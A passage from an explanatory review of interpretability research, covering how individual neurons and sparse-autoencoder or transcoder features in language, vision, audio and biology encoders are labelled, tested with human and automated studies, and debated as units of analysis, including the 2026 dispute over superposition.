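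Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. BERT encodes similar sentences similarly, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, and a simple classifier could tell from the encodings which collection most sentences came from. The sentences at the far end of the same direction therefore form a different group of similar sentences in each collection. People reading the sentences may also see patterns that aren't there.

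This result may not apply fully to hidden units, which form a privileged basis, unlike the running list's coordinates. The recommendation to test a label on several datasets is still useful for any kind of neuron, especially in a general-purpose encoder, whose later users may have very different data.

### Synthesised images that mislead

Researchers can avoid relying on a dataset by synthesising an image that maximises a neuron's activation. But the network may process such an image differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) tested this on the output neurons of Inception-V1, an image network also known as GoogLeNet. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by the synthesised image for a class with those produced by photographs of that class. If the two kinds of image activate the output neuron for the same reasons, they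 should also activate similar neurons in earlier layers.

Geirhos and colleagues compared the neurons activated by synthesised images with those activated by photographs. In the first two thirds of the network, a synthesised cat image was about as similar to cat photographs as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The similarity increased only in the last third. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the synthesised images show something unrelated, with almost no change in how the network handles photographs.

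They support these experiments with a proof. Suppose we know exactly which images give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, what those activations are, and nothing else. Then for any method of predicting its activation on other images, some possible neuron with the same extremes would make the method wrong on at least one image by at least half the neuron's range. Always guessing the midpoint of the range would never be wrong by more than that. The result holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions, but it describes the worst case. Real neurons may be more regular, and experiments can measure whether synthesised images help people in practice.

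### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a test for this. A participant sees some reference images that activate a neuron very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then chooses which of two new photographs activates it more. Someone guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

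Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised reference images, so these images contain useful information. They reached 92% with ordinary photographs, and were also faster and more confident. Experts did no better than other people. The test requires no label, so it measures how well people can understand a neuron from examples.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compares nine image models on the same test, using over 130,000 responses about 767 units, mostly channels of convolutional networks. Participants scored around 80% for all the models when the references were photographs. Larger models and larger training sets didn't improve scores, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which was nearly ten years old.

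Those scores came from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new photographs were the most extreme in the collection. The team repeated the test for two models with photographs from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activations, which are still very high. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised references it was close to guessing. Participants had apparently learned what a unit's very top images look like, but not much about how it behaves in general. The top 20 clips in the dog example have the same weakness.

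Human tests are expensive. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model that measures how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new photographs, it computes

Δ = average similarity to the strongly activating references − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

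The estimated probability of a correct choice increases with the difference between the two values of Δ. These estimates correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 possible given the random variation in those scores. The team applied the method to more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that models with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units.

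In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the latest work in this line, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) question the two-choice test itself. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images give almost no information about what activates a neuron, so participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for a transformer, ViT-B/32.

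Participants could apparently still use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the two photographs. The size of this advantage depends on the model, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so their order reverses. The automated version also compares photographs with both sets of references, so it probably has the same flaw.

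Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests in which participants didn't have to choose between photographs. In one, participants saw examples of what activates a unit and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. In the other, they described the unit in their own words. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the unit's top images, and they also measured how much different people's descriptions agreed. The units were features learned by sparse autoencoders rather than neurons, because the team thought individual neurons were too often polysemantic.

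The study covered six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants:

| Encoder | Training | Location score (chance = 50) | Match with images (chance = 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
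| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four general-purpose encoders scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on location, match and agreement. This is the best human evidence so far that such encoders are harder to understand. But sparse autoencoders have errors of their own, so the results don't show that people would find the encoders' individual neurons harder to understand. The images and the method of choosing which features to test came from ImageNet, which may favour models trained on human labels.

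Accuracy on standard tasks didn't significantly predict the scores, but with six models the study could have detected only a very strong relation. Features active in a small part of the image were easier to understand than features spread over most of it. DINOv3's training encourages such local features, which may be why it scored better than DINOv2.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their descriptions were right. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed least, and they were worst at predicting where the features would be active.

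## Is a single neuron the right thing to look at?

Colin and colleagues avoided individual neurons because they thought too many were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Most recent interpretability tools don't use individual neurons either, largely for the same reason. In 2026 several papers argued that this was a mistake, and other researchers disagreed. The dispute affects every search described so far, because if neurons are the wrong unit, someone could examine all 36,864 of M2D's neurons and miss the hum of a recorder even though the encoder represents it clearly.

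### Polysemanticity and superposition

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). It responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition. Suppose a network has to represent three things (cat faces, car fronts and guitars) with only two neurons. It can give each one its own combination of activations, n₁ and n₂, and later layers can recover the three concepts by simple arithmetic, with negative results set to zero:

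| Picture | n₁ | n₂ | Cat face: n₁ − n₂ | Car front: n₁ + n₂ − 1 | Guitar: n₂ − n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guitar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat face and guitar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This made-up network is always right when a picture contains only one of the three. In the last row, it mistakes a cat next to a guitar for a car front. If such pictures are rare, the network can represent an extra concept while making few mistakes. Larger networks benefit more, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows extremely fast with the number of neurons, and concepts on such directions interfere with each other only slightly.

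Both neurons in the table are polysemantic. The grouping is arbitrary, since the network would work just as well if cats shared a neuron with guitars. If real networks are like this, we can learn almost nothing about how they work from a list of what activates each neuron.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to more than one concept, and superposition is one possible cause. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and every concept activates at least one neuron, some neurons must respond to more than one concept. But a neuron can also be polysemantic when there are no more concepts than neurons. Suppose two neurons with activations (n₁, n₂) represent only two concepts, and cat faces produce (2, 1) while car fronts produce (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but (2n₁ − n₂)/3 recovers "cat face" exactly, even when a car front is also present.

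The "unrelated" things may also have something in common that nobody noticed. Mu and Andreas's neuron for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to respond to vertical rails. The cat-and-car neuron may be similar. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review. If so, the neuron responds to one thing, and we need a better description of it. For a neuron that is in superposition, we need a way to separate the overlapping concepts.

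### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders, the source of the learned features in earlier sections, are meant to do this separating. Given a list of numbers x from the network under study, a sparse autoencoder works like this:

1. For each dictionary item j, compute a weighted sum of x and add a constant.
2. Keep only the k largest results and set the rest to zero. The numbers that remain are the activations fⱼ of the learned features. (Other versions use a penalty or a threshold to keep most activations at zero.)
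3. Multiply each fⱼ by that item's own direction dⱼ and add up the products, which gives x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Adjust all the weights to make x̂ as close to x as possible, and repeat with new inputs.

If we trained one on the toy network above with three dictionary items and k = 1, the best solution would have the directions (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), one per concept. It would still represent the cat with the guitar as a car, because the network's activations are identical in the two cases.

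A transcoder has the same structure, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Each of its items therefore has an input pattern and an output vector, as a neuron does, but there are many more items than neurons and only a few are active at once. Researchers can replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders and trace which items influence which.

Both tools only approximate the original network and leave the remaining error unexplained. They can also learn different features when retrained from a different random start.

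In 2023 these drawbacks seemed acceptable because so few neurons seemed interpretable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) cites two results from that year. In a small language model at Anthropic, a rater scored the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater had no idea what it responded to. OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and only about 1.7% counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

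### How many neurons does a simple task need?

Arora and colleagues gave one reason to doubt this verdict in January 2026. The small sets of units that they found for choosing between "are" and "is" are examples of circuits. For each circuit C they measured m(C), the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average, and computed

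faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. If the gap is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 with everything fixed, and 3.8 with only the circuit working normally, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5 = 0.94. The team also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit's units and leaving the others alone. If the circuit is complete, this should remove the model's preference for the right verb.

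Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. They used coordinates of the MLP's output as the "neurons", which require much larger circuits than hidden units do. They also picked units using a noisy estimate of how much each one matters. With a better method, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests, and sparse autoencoder features did no better. That is a very small share of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and a neuron used at two different words is counted twice in the 200.

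The team also studied questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

The verb sentences all came from four simple templates, so we can't tell from them how many neurons a harder task would need. The small circuit does show that hidden units can be a practical place to look for the causes of a model's behavior, though each neuron in it may have more than one meaning.

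### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons were the wrong unit, a transcoder should learn features quite different from them. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input pattern and output vector both closely matched those of a single neuron.

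In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary in the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter model. But they were active far more often than other dictionary items, so they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all activations, respectively. Early layers usually had few neuron features.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a dictionary of about 32,000 items, 9,800 items appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a dictionary of a million items, only 22,000 appeared in both runs, which is close to the layer's 20,480 units, counting each neuron twice.

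In gated models, it makes sense to count each neuron twice, once for its positive activations and once for its negative ones. The activation σ(g) × u is strongly positive only when g and u are both large, and strongly negative only when g is large and u is far below zero. These two input patterns are nearly perpendicular. A neuron that responds to one thing with positive activations and another with negative ones may look polysemantic simply because someone has combined the two sets of examples.

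Neurons also did well as classifiers. On a standard set of 113 sparse-probing tasks, they matched or beat the transcoder in all eight comparisons. The exception was detecting particular pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended this test to 1,500 word pairs, and the best neuron for each pair still separated texts with the pair from texts without it almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988. However, the text that most activated each chosen neuron almost never contained the right pair, while the text that most activated each chosen transcoder unit contained it 75.6% of the time. The neurons were presumably responding to something broader that happened to occur with the pair. So transcoders find specific concepts that have no neuron of their own, even when a neuron scores highly at classifying them.

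At their highest activations, neurons were about as consistent in what they responded to as transcoder items were, but they became noticeably less consistent when the two researchers sampled from the full range of activations. For example, a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red" activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, rather than a dedicated "red" neuron. The transcoder produced a cleaner "red" by combining two to four neurons.

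All these interpretability measurements were automated, with no human raters. They were made only on base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, and mostly on English text.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

In his essay, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a spare combination of neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published a second example.

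He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn. He found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in smaller networks covered coarser categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Superposition predicts instead that each neuron in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things.

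From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He thinks most of the apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons branching out during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list would think the three were unrelated.

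He calls all this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The second choice matters a lot. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines, and whether we count these as one thing or three depends on our categories as much as on the network.

His account of newer architectures is also hard to reconcile with the human tests in the last section. In Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's 2023 study, participants understood the units of newer image models no better than those of GoogLeNet. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Cammarata judged the last layer of networks he had modified himself, while the 2023 study covered existing models. But that study used many independent participants, and his essay relies mostly on his own interpretation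 of the neurons.

The companion paper has more measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to a few of them. The team reported the following:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations each time the model ran raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.
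- Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. The team identified roles by tracing which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later ones used it.
- Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, this recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

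The 95% figure is the weakest evidence of these, because random text seldom includes the near misses that would show a description is too broad. The word-pair test has the same weakness, and its AUC was 0.988 while the match rate was near zero. The 73% figure is better evidence, since predicting activations token by token requires a more precise description.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study polysemanticity by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, first for the tool John the Ripper and then for the author of the fourth Gospel, although it would look polysemantic from its inputs alone. In about 1% or fewer of the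 cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons chosen for what activates them and what they add to the output generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore more attractive to a user who has no labels, since one with good labels would still want to train a classifier.

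### Doubts about these claims

Cammarata's essay drew a lot of enthusiasm and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* summarises three responses that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture of interpretability much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

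Hilton's objection and the essay's main claim could both be right. Even a correct label for every neuron wouldn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together to produce an answer. Cammarata himself says it's still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) challenges the 92.2% result more specifically in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. As models grew, they needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone trying to follow what the larger model does with a single token therefore has about 20 times as many neurons to consider.

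inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire left one part of each layer untouched, an expert that processes every token. If you count that expert's neurons too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% that the paper's headline figure implies. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent specificity came from the router. A neuron that receives only one kind of token will look specific to that kind. Nobody has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, and the post is a first contribution from authors without a track record, so its numbers need a second look. The method is simple enough for others to repeat, though.

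In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong user, testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts Goodfire's results depend on. They suggest repeating the tests with gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. The concern is reasonable, because the apparent meaning of BERT's coordinates changed so much between Bolukbasi and colleagues' text collections.

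Another limit of the 2.9% figure is that it measures only how well the model does the job it was pretrained for. The weak activations that Goodfire removed could still matter to a linear head, so this limit matters more for reused models than for chatbots.

### A blinded comparison in cell biology

*Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of neurons against learned features in a scientific encoder. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active thousands of genes are in one cell. The team studied two encoders that turn these measurements into a list of numbers, scGPT (512 numbers per cell) and scVI (50 numbers per cell). They trained sparse autoencoders with 5,000 features for scGPT, 80 of them active at a time, and 500 features for scVI, with 8 active at a time.

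For each encoder, the researchers picked 20 learned features and 20 neurons at random and showed them to an immunologist, who didn't know which were which. The immunologist saw the ten cells that activated each unit most and the genes responsible. To find those genes, the researchers took a highly activating cell and a very similar cell that didn't activate the unit, then replaced the first cell's gene values with the second's, one gene at a time. They counted a gene as responsible if replacing its value reduced the activation.

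For both encoders, the immunologist could interpret more of the learned features than of the neurons. Some features matched cell types, such as muscle cells, and others matched processes, such as the release of molecules that attract immune cells. The features also did better than the neurons in an automatic comparison with known biological pathways. But nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or the automatic method. The study was also small, with one immunologist judging 20 units of each kind.

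The "neurons" here appear to be the coordinates of the encoding, the 512 or 50 numbers the encoder outputs, rather than neurons in the sense that the 2026 papers use. Units of this kind also did badly in Arora and colleagues' comparison, so the result fits with hidden units being interpretable and the encoder's outputs being tangled.

Linda Linsefors (2026) expects this combination in transformers, arguing in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the running list needs to compress information much more than the MLP neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The first point is plausible for M2D, whose 36,864 neurons all write to a running list of only 768 coordinates.

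Tangled outputs make a linear head hard to understand. Claye and colleagues fitted classifiers to scGPT's outputs and to the learned features. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 0.87 with the outputs and 0.86 with the features for cell type, and 0.48 and 0.49 for the stage of the cell cycle. But the weights on the features were easier to interpret. For the cell cycle, the features with large weights mostly involved genes that biologists already use to recognise one of the stages, while the outputs with large weights didn't appear relevant.

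Interpreting learned features also assumes that a direction has one meaning and that its strength only shows how much of that meaning is present. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction as a counterexample. Adding it to a language model's activations at four different strengths made the model do four different tasks. Hewitt built the direction deliberately, so it doesn't show that naturally occurring features behave this way, but it does mean that learned features need the same tests as neurons, including at weak and moderate activations.

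### Do these results apply to self-supervised encoders?

Almost all the evidence for neurons comes from language models and from one image classifier. The language models were also pretrained without human labels, so the lack of labels can't be what makes neurons hard to interpret. But their outputs are words, which people can understand, and a late neuron has to make some words more likely than others. Shone and Dunlap could tell that the "John" neuron had a single effect by looking at those words. M2D's outputs are 3,840 unlabelled numbers, so the same method can't be used until someone fits a head to them, and then it applies only to that head's task.

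InceptionV1 is further from a self-supervised encoder because its last layer feeds directly into outputs for human-named classes, so training encourages its neurons to line up with nameable things. DINOv3 and M2D have no such outputs during pretraining. The figure of 99–100% may therefore be more informative about classifiers than about image networks in general. Consistent with this, Colin and colleagues found that people understood the features of a supervised model better than those of general-purpose encoders, although they tested learned features rather than single neurons.

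Model size may matter as well. The smallest Gemma 3 has about 37,000 neurons, nearly the same number as M2D, and it needed 38% of them per token to stay within the 2.9% limit. If small audio and image encoders behave like small language models, their activity will be much less sparse than Goodfire's headline figure suggests. The effect of depth is also uncertain. Transcoders matched neurons mainly in the later layers of language models, and this could be because those layers are late or because they are close to the output words.

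Anyone with access to an encoder can test this by comparing its hidden neurons with random mixtures of them, as Bau and colleagues did. If the neurons matched far more concepts than the mixtures did, that would be a good reason to study the encoder neuron by neuron. If both matched a similar number of concepts, learned features would be the better place to start.

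## Do encoders have neurons for classes they were never taught?

Self-supervised pretraining uses no class labels. M2D's two million training clips must have included many coughs, but nothing identified them as coughs. If some of M2D's neurons respond mainly to coughs anyway, that would help explain why a linear head can learn to detect coughs without any change to the encoder. It would also mean that people could find such neurons in an encoder before anyone had chosen a task.

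CLIP's multimodal neurons don't settle the question, because CLIP's training captions named many of the things those neurons respond to. Models trained on examples of a class without its name provide better evidence.

### The sentiment neuron

In the best-known case, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that processes text in order and updates a list of numbers at each step. This one processed one byte (roughly one character) at a time and had a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained it only to predict the next byte.

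The team then fitted linear heads to these 4,096 units to classify reviews as positive or negative, and noticed that one unit tracked sentiment by itself. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a head that used all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit's value at 1 made the model generate positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it generate mostly complaints.

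The network had a neuron for sentiment, a class nobody had taught it, but the same information was available from many other units. Radford and colleagues had taken the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% to suggest that this one unit represented almost everything the model had learned about sentiment. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the unit and fitted new heads to the other 4,095. Accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on a set of short film-review sentences it rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also fitted 1,000 heads to random groups of 100 units, and most of these did better on the short sentences than the sentiment unit alone.

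It's also unclear whether the unit represents a review's overall verdict. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every short test sentence, the accuracy of a head using all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The head used the units' values at the end of the text, which apparently depended heavily on the last word. Averaging each unit's values over the whole text removed this weakness.

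Studies of later language models have looked for directions in activation space rather than single neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* found that one direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models and tasks.

### Training with and without labels

In February 2026, Kawamura and colleagues published what they believe is the first systematic study of neurons in a general-purpose, self-supervised audio model. They compared the model, M2D, with a supervised network of the same architecture. Both learned from AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips, but only the supervised one learned to predict AudioSet's 527 labels. The researchers then ran eight other datasets through both networks and used AAPE, the entropy score described earlier, to pick class-specific neurons. Coverage is the share of classes that have such neurons.

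| Dataset | Classes | Neurons per class: M2D | Neurons per class: supervised | Coverage: M2D | Coverage: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 6 acted emotions | 172.0 | 98.7 | 100% | 100% |
| ESC-50 | 50 everyday sounds | 37.9 | 24.7 | 98% | 94% |
| GISE-51 | 51 everyday sounds | 42.3 | 23.4 | 100% | 80% |
| GTZAN | 10 music genres | 70.2 | 48.1 | 100% | 75% |
| NSynth | Synthesiser notes | 98.5 | 49.7 | 100% | 100% |
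| Surge | 9 octaves | 164.9 | 81.7 | 100% | 100% |
| VoxCeleb1 | Speaker's gender and nationality | 28.7 | 8.4 | 100% | 49% |
| VoxForge | 6 languages | 199.2 | 106.7 | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | | **101.7** | **55.2** | **almost 100%** | **87%** |

(The 75% for GTZAN can't be a simple count, since it would mean seven and a half genres out of ten.)

Kawamura and colleagues conclude that M2D's nearly complete coverage probably underlies its success on new tasks, and that a fixed set of training labels may limit the supervised network. The table is weaker evidence for these conclusions than it appears to be.

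This method easily produces high coverage. For ESC-50, the entropy cut-off keeps up to 737 neurons, whatever the network has learned. If we assigned 737 neurons to the 50 classes at random, the chance of a particular class getting none would be 0.98⁷³⁷, or about one in three million. M2D's coverage is therefore not surprising in itself, and the gaps in the supervised network's coverage need more explanation.

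The number of neurons per class is also ambiguous. By the earlier calculation, the method assigned each of M2D's selected neurons for VoxForge to an average of at least three of the six languages, compared with at least 1.7 for the supervised network. M2D's higher number of neurons per class could partly mean that its neurons are less specific.

VoxCeleb1 has the largest difference in coverage, but it also has very little data per class. The study used 1,500 clips covering two genders and 35 countries, an average of about 21 clips per combination if every combination occurred. Some neurons will seem specific to such small classes by chance, and the study has no shuffled-label test to show how many.

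Coverage doesn't predict accuracy well, either. Niizumi and colleagues compared M2D with AST, a supervised network of the same size that also learned from AudioSet's labels. With a linear head on the frozen encoder, AST recognised GTZAN's genres 84.3% of the time and M2D 84.1%, although the supervised network in Kawamura and colleagues' study had neurons for only 75% of the genres. Both networks in that study had neurons for all six languages in VoxForge, but AST's accuracy was 81.2% and M2D's was 98.3%. AST isn't the supervised network in the neuron study, so this comparison is only approximate.

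The supervised network had also been taught some of the classes that the study treats as new. Google's list of AudioSet labels includes "Male speech, man speaking", and the labels on AudioSet examples on Hugging Face include "Female speech, woman speaking", "Disco" and "Country".

### Neurons that respond in more than one dataset

Comparing datasets is more informative than the counts. If a neuron responds to a quirk of one dataset, such as a particular microphone, it probably won't be selected for the same class in another. Kawamura and colleagues therefore computed the IoU between the set of neurons selected for a class in one dataset and the set selected for a class in another. They call this the common neuron ratio.

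The clearest match was for speakers' gender. In M2D, the neurons for women of various nationalities in VoxCeleb1 overlapped mainly with the neurons for women in CREMA-D, and the same was true for men. VoxCeleb1 contains recordings of celebrities and CREMA-D contains acted emotional speech, so the two have little in common besides the voices. The supervised network had almost no such overlap, even though it was trained with labels for male and female speech. A network may therefore have learned about a class even if it has no shared neurons for it.

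Both networks also had neurons that responded to the same octave in NSynth and Surge, especially among the lowest and highest notes, even though the two datasets contain notes made with different kinds of synthesis.

The overlap was generally smaller for everyday sounds. Kawamura and colleagues compared matching classes in ESC-50 and GISE-51, such as "thunderstorm" and "thunder". Toilet flushes and laughter had relatively high overlap. But the neurons for "train" overlapped more with those for "wind" than with those for trains in the other dataset, and the neurons for "cough" overlapped more with those for "dog" than with those for coughs. They suggest that many train recordings have wind in the background, and that some coughs sound like dogs.

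Within single datasets, some classes shared more neurons than others:

- **Emotions.** Anger shared neurons with happiness, while disgust, fear, sadness and neutral speech shared neurons with one another. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the neurons respond to arousal, meaning how agitated or calm a speaker sounds. They call the match partial, and fear is an awkward case because people usually class it as a high-arousal emotion. Loudness might explain the grouping equally well.
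- **Languages.** German shared neurons with English, and Spanish, French, Italian and Russian shared neurons with one another. The researchers connect this to language families and to how clearly speakers pronounce unstressed vowels. Russian doesn't fit, since it isn't a Romance language and it weakens unstressed vowels considerably.
- **Genres.** Classical music and jazz shared an unusually large number of neurons in both networks, perhaps because singing is less central to them than to pop.

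A neuron that responds to agitated speech would be useful for recognising anger, but it would be misleading to call it an anger neuron.

### Switching off the shared neurons

Kawamura and colleagues also tested whether these neurons affect classification. They trained linear heads on M2D's outputs, set selected neurons to zero, and measured the heads' accuracy for each class.

For CREMA-D, switching off the 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy for both emotions and changed it only slightly for the others. Switching off 22 random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the emotions. This is reasonable evidence that the heads rely on the selected neurons for anger and happiness.

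For GTZAN, they switched off the 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz. Before that, the head had recognised both genres with 100% accuracy. The researchers mainly report an improvement for country and pop, and they mention no loss for classical or jazz. They suggest that the head had misclassified some country and pop clips because it relied too heavily on these neurons. That may be right, but the result shows only that the neurons affect the head's decisions, not that the head needs them to recognise classical music or jazz. Niizumi and colleagues describe a GTZAN test set of only 290 clips, or about 29 per genre, so one clip changes a genre's accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. CREMA-D's test set has 1,551 clips for six emotions, which makes small changes easier to trust.

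Both experiments lack some useful controls. The comparison uses a single random set of neurons of the same size, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged over five random sets in their study of emotion neurons. AAPE also selects neurons that are unusually active for a class, so zeroing them removes more activity than zeroing random neurons. A fairer comparison would use random neurons from the same layers with similar activity. The researchers could also have switched off neurons for sadness, for example, to see whether accuracy for anger fell just as much, or held the neurons at their average activity instead of zero.

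### Objects that nobody named

Ke and colleagues looked for neurons for untaught visual classes in CVCL, a model trained on about 200 hours of head-camera video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The training data paired 600,285 video frames with 37,500 things that adults said to the child. The researchers had a list of the words in this speech, so they could look for neurons for objects that nobody had mentioned, such as rugs.

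CLIP-Dissect had already given each neuron a label, and some of the labels were clearly wrong. To check them, the team used the neurons as classifiers:

1. Choose a word, such as "rug", and find the neuron that matches it best.
2. Show the model four pictures, one of which contains a rug.
3. Pick the picture that activates the neuron most.

This gave the right picture 76.8% of the time for words that were missing from the speech and 79.5% for words that were in it, compared with 25% for guessing. A second model, trained on the same child's video without speech, scored 78.0% for the missing words, so these neurons didn't need spoken names to develop.

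The test covered only the object classes for which CLIP-Dissect had found a neuron, which were fewer than half. Some of the pictures used to label the neurons also came from the test dataset, so a neuron could have been chosen because it happened to suit those pictures. The team knew which words were missing, but they had no access to the child's video, so they couldn't check how often rugs appeared in it.

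### Diagnoses in patient tables

The evidence from tabular data is weaker. Knauer and Rodner gave TabPFN 64 facts about each emergency patient, including vital signs, medical history and main complaint, and had it predict outcomes such as hospital admission. They then looked for neurons that responded to the patients' diagnostic codes, which the model had not been asked to predict.

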